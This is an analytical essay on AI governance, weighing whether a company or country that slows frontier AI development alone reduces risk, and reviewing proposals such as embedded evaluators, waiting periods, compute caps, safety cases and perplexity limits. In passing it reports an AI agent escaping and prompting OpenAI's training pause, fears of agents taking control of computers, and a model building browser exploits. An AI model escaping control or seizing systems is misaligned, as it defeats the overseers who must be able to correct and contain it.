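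A model that is months behind the leader can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. If a leader pauses, anyone with enough chips to build on the latest open-weight model may therefore catch up.

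### Racing to get a lead

If leads are too short to be useful, a careful company might try to lengthen its own. The economist Nicholas Decker argued for this in November 2026. A company can reduce the danger by monitoring training more or by waiting whenever something looks risky, but both are expensive. Decker thinks a company can afford them only if it is ahead of at least the trailing companies and has some market power, meaning it can charge more than its costs without losing its customers to a competitor. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies (Decker, 2026, *Three Points About AI Safety*).

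The economic argument that market power lets a company be more careful is plausible, and it fits the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms put a larger share of their resources into safety when they have fewer competitors. But the company's owners could equally spend the profits from that market power on going faster.

Decker's timing also depends on a forecast that there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, so Decker thinks using up a lead now would waste it. Decker expects a pause over the models of 2026 to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's 2019 decision not to release its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Someone who shares Amodei's fear that agents could take control of computers across the internet within a year would draw a different conclusion from the same economics. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker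 promised that the views in it were independent.

Decker also objects that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI is aligned, so a pause until someone does would never end. This is a reason not to wait for proof, but it doesn't rule out a pause by an actor with a lead, which would end when a rival caught up.

Despite the usual objection, racing to gain a lead doesn't have to shorten everybody's time if the leader then waits. Suppose two companies are level and would each reach dangerous AI in 24 months. The careful one speeds up, comes close to dangerous AI in 18 months, and then waits for six. Dangerous AI still arrives in month 24, so the total time is unchanged, but researchers can study a more advanced model for the last six months. That is a gain if the more advanced model makes their work more productive.

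Now suppose the rival copies some of the leader's methods, or works harder because it is behind, and will finish in month 21. The leader can then wait only three months, and research in those three months, with the system almost finished, has to achieve more than the six months of ordinary research that the race removed. The careful company is still more likely to be first than if the two were level, so the race may reduce risk through the replacement effect. But if its closest rival is almost as careful, that benefit is small compared with the lost time.

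### A country that slows alone

A government can stop domestic companies from replacing one another by slowing them all, but another country could still take their place. If the United States slows down, the country nearly everyone in this debate has in mind is China.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would be the most powerful weapon people had ever made, and that whoever dominated AI might dominate the world. Arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But AI is improving so quickly that if the main developers halted, somebody else could soon overtake them. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to stay ahead and that "all paths to safe AGI flow through American hegemony". In November 2026, Amodei called a stop undesirable for a similar reason, writing that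 "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

This argument adds a second danger to the loss of control. A government that controlled a superintelligence could use it to rule permanently, without needing the consent of its people or even the loyalty of its soldiers, and that could also be an existential catastrophe. Let ℓ be the chance that a country loses control of its AI, and d the chance that it keeps control but uses the AI to do permanent and drastic harm. The risk if that country is first is

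r = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × d

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that d is 5% for the United States and 25% for China. If each has a 20% chance of losing control, the risk is 24% if the United States is first and 40% if China is, so who is first changes the risk by 16 percentage points. If each has a 90% chance of losing control, the figures are 90.5% and 92.5%, a difference of only 2 points. People who argue about whether America can safely slow down are therefore often disagreeing about ℓ, the chance of losing control. Some also doubt that d differs much between the two countries, because they do not trust the current American government to respect individual rights.

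A slowdown in one country could also move some of the work abroad. Opponents of a pause warned in the 2023 debate that the least cautious researchers would join companies in countries that hadn't paused, and that those countries' governments would court AI investment in the meantime. As foreign developers caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow, and the country might then resume development in a rush rather than in stages.

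Safety rules that cost little would not have these effects. Supporters of regulation have guessed that requiring outside audits and chips that reveal their location would add about 1% to the cost of AI. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Losing 1% of that 7.2-fold advantage would reduce it to 7.1-fold. If American computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI, the country would make up the loss in less than five days. Selling chips to China would reduce the advantage far more. If sales doubled China's share and left America's unchanged, the advantage would fall to 3.6-fold.

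Critics think 1% is much too low, because tracking chips would require changes to how companies sell them and run data centres. Even if the true figure were 5%, American companies would make up the loss in a little over three weeks. Rules meant to slow AI down could set them back much further. At the same growth rate, a limit that halved the computing power companies could use would set them back by more than ten months, longer than most estimates of the lead over China. The United States can therefore require a good deal of testing and monitoring without China's cooperation and still keep its lead, but it would probably lose that lead in a long slowdown.

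The European Union's experience can't show what happens when a leader in AI slows down, because none of Europe's technology companies led the field. People in this debate often cite the EU as a warning because it adopted a broad AI law and has a weak AI industry, but its companies were already behind for other reasons before the law existed.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project agrees that the American lead is short but draws a different conclusion. The lead is much shorter than the many years of slowdown Lifland wants, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China whatever it does. Lifland therefore proposes a conditional pause, in which America stops first and negotiates. Only if China keeps racing would America resume, and it would then also look for ways to slow China down. Amodei considers a pause infeasible as well as undesirable, partly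 out of a belief that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Whether the United States should pause first depends on how likely a pause is to produce an agreement and how much a failed pause would raise the risk. Suppose the risk is 30% if both countries race and 10% if they agree to slow down, and that no agreement is possible unless the United States pauses first. Suppose also that a failed pause uses up part of the American lead and raises the risk to 32%. Pausing first is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of producing an agreement. If a failed pause would raise the risk to 40%, the chance has to be more than 1 in 3. If the United States could also get an agreement by negotiating without a pause, only the extra chance that the pause adds should count.

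The longer the United States holds back before giving up on talks, the more of its lead it loses. Three months of talks would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead and all of a three-month one. The United States would still have most of the world's AI chips when it resumed development, so it might regain the lead, but only by racing again.

No American government has yet slowed its companies, so nobody has seen how China would respond. The company slowdowns of 2026 provide some indirect evidence. Through most of 2025, the AI Security Institute put open-weight models 6–10 months behind on hacking. By July 2026 the gap had shrunk to 4–7 months, before the American pauses could have had much effect. The gap has broadly held since, although OpenAI paused some of its training twice and Anthropic postponed its next model. On the institute's new tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in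 November, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Chinese developers therefore gained more ground while American companies were racing than while some of them were holding back. But those slowdowns lasted weeks and the estimates are only accurate to within months, so a modest gain would not have shown up.

Chinese companies did not visibly follow the American ones either. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after the heads of the leading American companies endorsed a slowdown, though it had probably done most of the work on the model before the endorsement.

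The Chinese government has shown that it will accept somewhat slower AI development to protect its political control. It restricts what its companies' AI may do, and some people in China argue that these limits hold the country's developers back. Its views on superintelligence are less clear, but some observers believe its leaders do not expect it at all. If so, China is less likely to take America's place in a race to build superintelligence, but also has less reason to join a pause.

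## Whether slowing alone leads others to slow

When one company slows down, it may change what its rivals, governments or the public believe about AI, and they may then slow AI development too. Many arguments for stopping first depend on this effect, which nobody has measured. There is little evidence that any developer has slowed down because a rival did. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown within hours of one another, but they were responding to an essay.

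### The case against stopping first

A dispute about this effect began in November 2026 over Alexander's *Against SURA*, which criticises the view that careful people should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander's definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers employees and countries as well as companies. Under SURA, worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to keep racing.

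Alexander supports a global pause and calls the efforts to get one Plan A. Plan C is everything else, chiefly the fallback in which careful companies use their joint lead to work on safety. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so a large part of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. But a company that has already stopped developing AI has no lead to use in this way.

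People who see little danger in AI will ignore a call to stop unilaterally. The companies and employees who follow it will be the most careful, and the rest will continue the race. The call therefore removes the actors with the lowest r from the sum that gives the world's risk.

Alexander adds that the two plans need different kinds of work. Plan A benefits from public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying a pause, while Plan C benefits from convincing AI companies to take alignment seriously. Alexander also thinks that stopping alone makes Plan A less likely. This could happen if a company that stops loses influence, and politicians then hear about AI mainly from less worried companies.

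### What stopping first has to achieve

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Let g be the chance of a global pause if the careful companies stay in the race, and Δ the amount by which that chance rises if they stop. Let R(pause) be the risk of catastrophe under a global pause. Without a global pause, the risk is R(in) if the careful companies are still at the frontier and R(out) if they are not. Stopping first lowers the total risk when

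Δ × [R(out) − R(pause)] > (1 − g) × [R(out) − R(in)]

The left side is the benefit of a likelier global pause. The right side is the harm of losing the careful companies if the pause would have failed anyway. The table shows how large Δ must be if the chance of a global pause starts at 10% and the risk under such a pause is 10%. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Risk with careful companies at the frontier | Risk after they stop | Needed rise in the chance of a pause |
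|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies stop for good | 40% | 50% | 22.5 points |
| They stop briefly, then resume | 40% | 42% | 5.6 points |
| Almost any builder would fail | 90% | 95% | 5.3 points |
| All builders are equally dangerous | 40% | 40% | Any rise |

In the first row, the chance of a global pause has to more than triple, from 10% to 32.5%. A few companies seem unlikely to achieve this by stopping, so Alexander's argument is strong for anyone who accepts numbers like these. It is much weaker for people who think almost any builder would fail. If stopping makes a global pause less likely, as Alexander believes, Δ is negative and stopping first raises the risk in all four rows.

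### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause and admits this deep into the essay. In the version Irving defends, the company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. If the attempt fails, the company loses part of its lead, but it keeps its researchers, who move to alignment and product work in the meantime, and can return to the frontier. The second row of the table covers this case, where a much smaller rise in the chance of a global pause is enough.

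A company that pauses alone can also define the pause for itself by deciding which of its existing teams and projects have to stop. This is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company. Irving suggests that the company could then work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen its definition.

A company could instead promise to pause only if others do, and it would give up nothing if they refused. Irving does not think this promise is easier to obtain, because the company would have to commit to acting on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' conduct and intentions, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

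OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 would have been ambiguous evidence for a company that had promised to pause as soon as OpenAI did. The company could have argued that the pause met its condition. It could also have argued that the pause did not count, because OpenAI had stopped over an escaped agent and meant to start again.

Irving's version still has this difficulty, because the company has to judge whether its rivals have followed before it decides whether to resume. It would earn more by resuming, so it would probably treat unclear evidence as a sign that they haven't. But by then it would have paused for some time, while a company that waits for others to join might never pause at all.

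Short leads are a more serious problem. CA23 estimated that Anthropic had less than a month of lead time to use, and a pause of a few weeks gives a legislature almost no time to respond. A company that wants to influence governments may have to hold back for so long that it ends up in the first row of the table. Rival companies can react faster than governments, but they can also wait if they expect the pause to end soon.

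### Whether the two strategies conflict

Mowshowitz agrees that the world should prepare for a global pause to fail, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he disputes that calling for companies to stop undermines that preparation. He thinks actions that help one plan mostly help the other too, though by different amounts. He also thinks the world as a whole should pursue both plans, but that this doesn't mean every person or group should.

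Mowshowitz replies that losing every careful company and employee would hurt Plan C, but a published appeal only leads a few more people to resign or makes a company slightly more cautious. He expects reasonable appeals to help even Plan C on balance, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear.

The formula gives a rough test for such small steps. With the numbers from the first row, a step that adds one percentage point to the risk if there is no global pause has to add 2.9 points to the chance of a pause to offset this. A researcher's resignation might pass this test easily, because a large company can replace one researcher, while millions of people may hear about the resignation.

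Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached a very wide audience. Farrier (2026) complained in *Please Stop It* that the resignation and the posts that followed had led every major news outlet to cover the claims "in breathless hyperbole". As Farrier's reaction shows, some people who hear a warning conclude that the industry is exaggerating, which weakens this kind of persuasion. Amodei has also noted that warnings about AI lead people to accuse Anthropic of hype.

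*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion about alignment jobs from the ease of replacing staff. Plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, so if a worried person turns one down, it will go to someone just as able who does not care about existential risk. Halberstadt nevertheless thinks that a resignation can influence the employer and the public, especially if several employees coordinate it. He recommends that people publish their red lines before taking the job. This conditional promise is easier to keep than a company's, because it depends on what the employer does and not on what rivals intend.

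Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, reports that some opponents of stopping alone also worry about alarming the public, which they regard as a "wild and crazy god" that could be awakened with unpredictable results. Grace does not think involving the public is very dangerous. She considers it far worse to restrict AI too little than too much, and thinks a world that stopped would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. Those who fear, as wolajacy does, that a pause would end investment in AI have more reason to worry that the public reaction would go too far.

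### A small group that trusts itself

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He compares it with the attitude of American technologists who openly want their own side to dominate. Alexander's version is more thoughtful in tone, but both start from the belief that one's own side is good and should therefore get there first.

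Buterin tests such a plan with a form of the golden rule, which says that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because any company can believe that it is the careful one, and if two companies both believe this, they will race each other.

Buterin also uses a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are in the right. Logical debate is asymmetric because it is easier to find evidence for a true claim, while violence is symmetric because a punch hits equally hard whoever is right. Buterin argues that a race to superintelligence resembles violence, because chips work as well for a reckless company as for a careful one. He holds all of this with only medium confidence, and thinks AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to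 "small-coalition" thinking.

Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would lead instead. He argues that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because judging them more charitably would make its own speed harder to defend on safety grounds. Zarkesh did not fully notice this reasoning in himself until he had left. The online essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2* similarly describes people who persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. It argues that their reluctance to support a pause can spread to well-meaning colleagues.

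These are personal impressions, and someone who has quit a job has reasons to think badly of it. Distrust of a rival may also be justified. But if Zarkesh is right, the persuasion effect may be weakest among companies that see themselves as careful, where people expect it to be strongest. Such a company may treat a rival's slowdown as a chance to take a safer lead, and feel no need to slow down too.

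*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a post in which Alexander answers Buterin. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange a pause among themselves, but he rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils in American politics, and would not ask their candidates to drop out. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He still uses Twitter, though he wishes nobody did, because otherwise bad people would dominate the discussion there.

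Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on safety decides to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the company's own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. An employee has to decide whether to stay.

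Most of Alexander's comparisons leave out what makes AI unusual, which is that a careful company might cause the disaster it wants to prevent by building a superintelligence that kills everyone. A vote for the Democrats or a Ukrainian victory carries no large risk of this kind. Pace's analogies include this risk, but the Mexican one also supposes a government strong enough to stop both groups, whereas a company that stops alone cannot stop its rivals. The doomsday device is the closest comparison for an employee, but even there the answer depends on how much safer the company's device would be.

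### Whether it is wrong to build it at all

The doomsday analogy also raises a moral question that no forecast can settle. Some people hold that nobody may build something that might kill everyone, whatever others do. That principle would still apply if stopping alone persuaded nobody, and even if it raised the risk. The claim that stopping alone makes a catastrophe less likely is about consequences, and could be true even if there were nothing wrong with building AI.

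Mowshowitz makes both claims but keeps them separate. He is not a deontologist, someone who judges acts right or wrong in themselves and not only by their results, but he thinks building such a thing looks wrong by deontological standards. In his view, the obvious response is to stop, and anyone who continues needs a very good reason. Alexander tries to supply that reason with his analogies. But someone who regards the act as forbidden and someone who wants to know which choice leaves more people alive cannot use the prohibition or the analogies to convince each other.

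The prohibition also needs a risk threshold, because almost any powerful technology has a tiny chance of ending in disaster. Economic models like Jones's can justify accepting a risk of several percent. Amodei avoids the conflict by disputing the premise, since he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

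### The race to the top

Anthropic has a theory of how one company can influence the others, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this theory, a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt them. The phrase does not refer to a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei thinks all of this works best for a leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

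Amodei's account is plausible, but he gives no figures and heads a company that needs it to be true. It also fits some practices better than others. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee who speaks only for himself, distinguishes three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", which means holding back development when safety requires it. A company can copy a rival's safety method or risk test without falling behind, but if it copies restraint, it may fall behind unless the others hold back too.

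Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is a recent practice that may be spreading. In September 2026 Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from later that month, advocated similar steps across the industry. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify, but a company can let them in without slowing down.

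A leading company can also push its rivals to speed up. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents for safety and transparency, but believes that it has greatly accelerated the race, both by advancing the frontier itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. If rivals pay this much attention to Anthropic, they would presumably notice if it slowed down. But to slow down too, they would need a reason other than the self-interest that can lead them to match a faster rival.

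### What happened on 12 September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Brewster (2026) reported the same day, in *'Dario is right'*, that Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Martin adds that Google leaders joined them within 24 hours.

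This change, though remarkable among people who rarely agree, is weak evidence that a company that slows alone persuades its rivals to follow, because Anthropic had not yet slowed down. That day, Amodei committed the company to only one step on its own, letting in the evaluators, and left limits on the rate of progress to industry-wide coordination. The other company heads were therefore endorsing a proposal for everyone to slow down together. Anthropic did not postpone its next pretraining run until November, after its rivals had spoken.

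The essay may not have changed many minds either. The replies came within hours, which suggests that the people who wrote them already held the view. Two months earlier, employees of the leading companies had asked for help in pacing AI research. Martin names several other causes of the shift in opinion, including the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic report on people who had tried to use Claude for research into biological weapons, and a steady build-up of warnings from scientists. Coxon had also resigned days before. Any of these could have moved Altman and Musk without Amodei. The essay may mostly have shown each of them that the others would say the same thing, which helps in a stag hunt because each player wants to cooperate only if the others will.

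Endorsing a slowdown is also easy, even for a company that does not fear its own product. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a company sincerely fears its product. If a sincere company would call for a slowdown 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, hearing such a call raises the 20% only to 27%. Now suppose the company actually stops training, a sacrifice that a sincere company would make half the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time. That raises the 20% to 71%. Stopping can therefore persuade a rival that the company is afraid when an endorsement would not, but the rival may still think the fear is mistaken.

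### Whether behaviour changed

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned four days after the essay that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. Martin pointed to the financial pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks also fell that week. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, which could cost the company something but doesn't directly slow its research.

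OpenAI did pause training later that month, but because an agent had escaped. Anthropic's steps in November are a better test of whether others follow. According to Zarkesh, the company postponed its next model and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. The pause that Irving recommends also includes moving researchers this way. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. No rival had visibly matched these steps by early December, but that is too soon to conclude that none will, and a company could slow its internal research without announcing it.

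Companies have been more willing to share information. In November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Zarkesh says these figures are among AI companies' most closely guarded, and that OpenAI published them without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. He considers this an act of good faith, though he suspects that OpenAI may also expect limits based on perplexity to favour it. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game.

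This is one of the clearest cases in which one company acted first and a rival followed within days. Both companies gave up some secrecy, but neither had to slow down. Their openness could still help a later slowdown by making it easier for each company to check whether the other was complying.

### Earlier cases of holding back

Anthropic held back a model once before, with little effect on its rivals. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a commercial race. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Hardly anyone outside the company knew about Claude in 2022, so the decision could not have persuaded many people to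 hold back. The episode did show that a rival can remove most of the benefit of holding back within months.

In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing decisions that had lost it money or part of its lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic when it decided in August to slow its Astra model, but a company that suspects its model is dangerously good at hacking has reason to wait whatever its rivals have done. When several companies face the same danger at about the same time, similar behaviour is weak evidence that one influenced another.

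### Safety pledges that did not last

Written safety policies have spread from one company to another more clearly than slowdowns have. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and wanted it to be "exportable", so that other companies could adopt something like it. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason the other companies published theirs.

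Anthropic originally promised in its safety policy to pause capabilities progress under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. It removed that promise in version 3.0, in early 2026. Zarkesh lists the removal among several cases in which safety policies gave way to competitive pressure. OpenAI had already revised its framework in April 2025 to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

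So the form of the policy spread, but even the company that promised to stop alone dropped the promise. We would expect this from Alexander's argument, because a company that believes its place at the frontier protects the world will not want to give up that place when the condition for pausing is met. Buterin's objection also fits, since the company judged for itself that the world was safer if it kept going.

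The change also makes later promises harder to believe. In the models of races, rivals slow down in response to a company's commitment only if they expect the company to keep it. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between version 3.0 and July 2026, though some revisions may have improved it. A rival considering following Anthropic's 14-day waiting period knows that Anthropic can end it at any time and has withdrawn a stronger promise before.

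## What is proposed instead of slowing alone

A developer that slows down alone cannot easily prove it, and it cannot make its rivals follow. Some of those rivals are in countries where its government has no power. Most alternatives still involve slowing down but try to fix one of these weaknesses. Others put safety research or society's defences first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals have little reason to believe that a developer has slowed down if they cannot observe it. Amodei therefore proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its AI has acceptable aims. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models,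 so they could learn of a new system before its release. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

One company can start this alone, and Anthropic's evaluators had begun work by November. Apollo Research, which published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic also wants a law requiring developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Companies might choose the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

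In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard rate of 12% a year, pacing can last only if rivals learn of a breakaway within about 0.7 years. Reports every six months would be just frequent enough, but could be far too infrequent if a company used a hidden model to speed up its own research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) doubts that even quarterly reports will be frequent enough in 2027. He adds that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even evaluators inside a company may struggle to tell whether the work is safe.

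Evaluators can report that a company has sped up, but they cannot make it slow down, and a company that let them in voluntarily can send them away. An evaluator who works at several companies also learns what each wants to hide from the others, so the reports would have to show whether a company is keeping its promises without revealing how its models work.

### Agreements between competitors

If companies would slow down only when their rivals do, a joint limit like the one Amodei proposed for democratic countries could help all of them. Companies could set one themselves only by agreement, and antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better products can harm customers much as an agreement to raise prices does, because they get less for their money. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally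 challenging" and need government support.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs regard the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce that November, most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The danger of a broad exemption is that companies allowed to discuss their pace of development in private could also discuss prices.

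OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a looser arrangement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer describes it as a set of common limits that each company would adopt individually. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. This arrangement may be the easiest to defend in court because competitors who act alike without agreeing to do so generally stay within antitrust law, although the subscribers' lawsuit tests how much they can say in public. However, a company can drop a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so rivals may also trust this arrangement the least.

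### Waiting periods and other laws

A law binds every company in a country without requiring the companies to agree among themselves. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

The speed limit would be a waiting period like Anthropic's, but it would last 60 to 90 days after the training of a significantly more capable model, and a government agency could make it much longer. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei calling it "a control rod", the part that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would cover all research on future capabilities for a fixed time, so officials would not have to separate routine uses of AI from dangerous ones. AI companies have used AI for years in routine jobs such as writing code to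 filter data, but it would be dangerous for an AI to build its own successor without human understanding.

A country can pass such a law alone, and a company can try out the rule before the law exists. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is doing so with a 14-day wait, which Amodei says could get longer.

The AI Futures Project expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the main milestones by only two to five months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), by one of the project's writers, suggests going further for now, with either a six-month wait or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. If the law applied the wait only to "significantly" better models, a company could split one large improvement into several small ones, none big enough to trigger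 the wait.

Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature, but he still prefers having the government make them to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

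Leicht expects American politicians to want to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a workable method by then, he thinks they will resort to blunt ones, such as shutting down a company or banning new models.

### What a limit should measure

Supporters of a common limit disagree about what to limit. Some would cap the computing power that companies use to improve AI. Others would require a company to show that a model is safe before continuing development, or would cap models' scores on a prediction test.

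Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. By the formula Tadepalli used, that cut would roughly halve the speed of progress even if research labour stayed the same. Under the proposal, each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. It would then publish the share of computing power used for each type of job, and an independent auditor would check the figures. A company could start publishing alone, and Larsen and Dean think this would let its competitors and the public trust it when it says it is pacing its development.

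But a cap on the share of computing power allows more computing as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, then in about 22 months 15% of its total will equal 64% of today's total. Westover mentions a fixed ceiling as an alternative, set at 10% of the spending at the end of 2026, which would not rise as companies buy more chips.

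Leicht likes that such limits are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. For example, a company can train its next model on conversations with customers, so chips that serve customers may also help its research. Larsen and Dean would make companies report this use separately. They also admit they have no precise definition of capability research. They would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This rule might discourage some useful safety research.

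A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under a rule based on safety cases, outside auditors would judge the argument, and a company that failed to convince them would have to halt until it had dealt with their concerns. Such a rule is attractive because a company with a safe model would not have to wait.

Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work might continue with official approval. The rule could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, since a bad result would stop their work. Westover adds that a rule about deployment does not address theft, because a spy could steal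 a company's methods before the company had deployed anything dangerous. This last objection applies less to Amodei's proposal, which requires a security assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model.

Westover also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. The driver may misjudge how quickly the brakes work. A company can adopt the rule without its rivals, but it then offers them only a promise to stop later. Westover thinks slowing down now would do far more to convince them.

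OpenAI prefers a limit based on perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the scores in shared safety standards.

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would let a developer pass each limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what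 models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is hard to answer until somebody proposes a number and a way to enforce it.

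Choosing the number would be difficult. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models on code that the company had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If the first limit were 0.05 below the latest score, OpenAI would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate and about four months at the new one.

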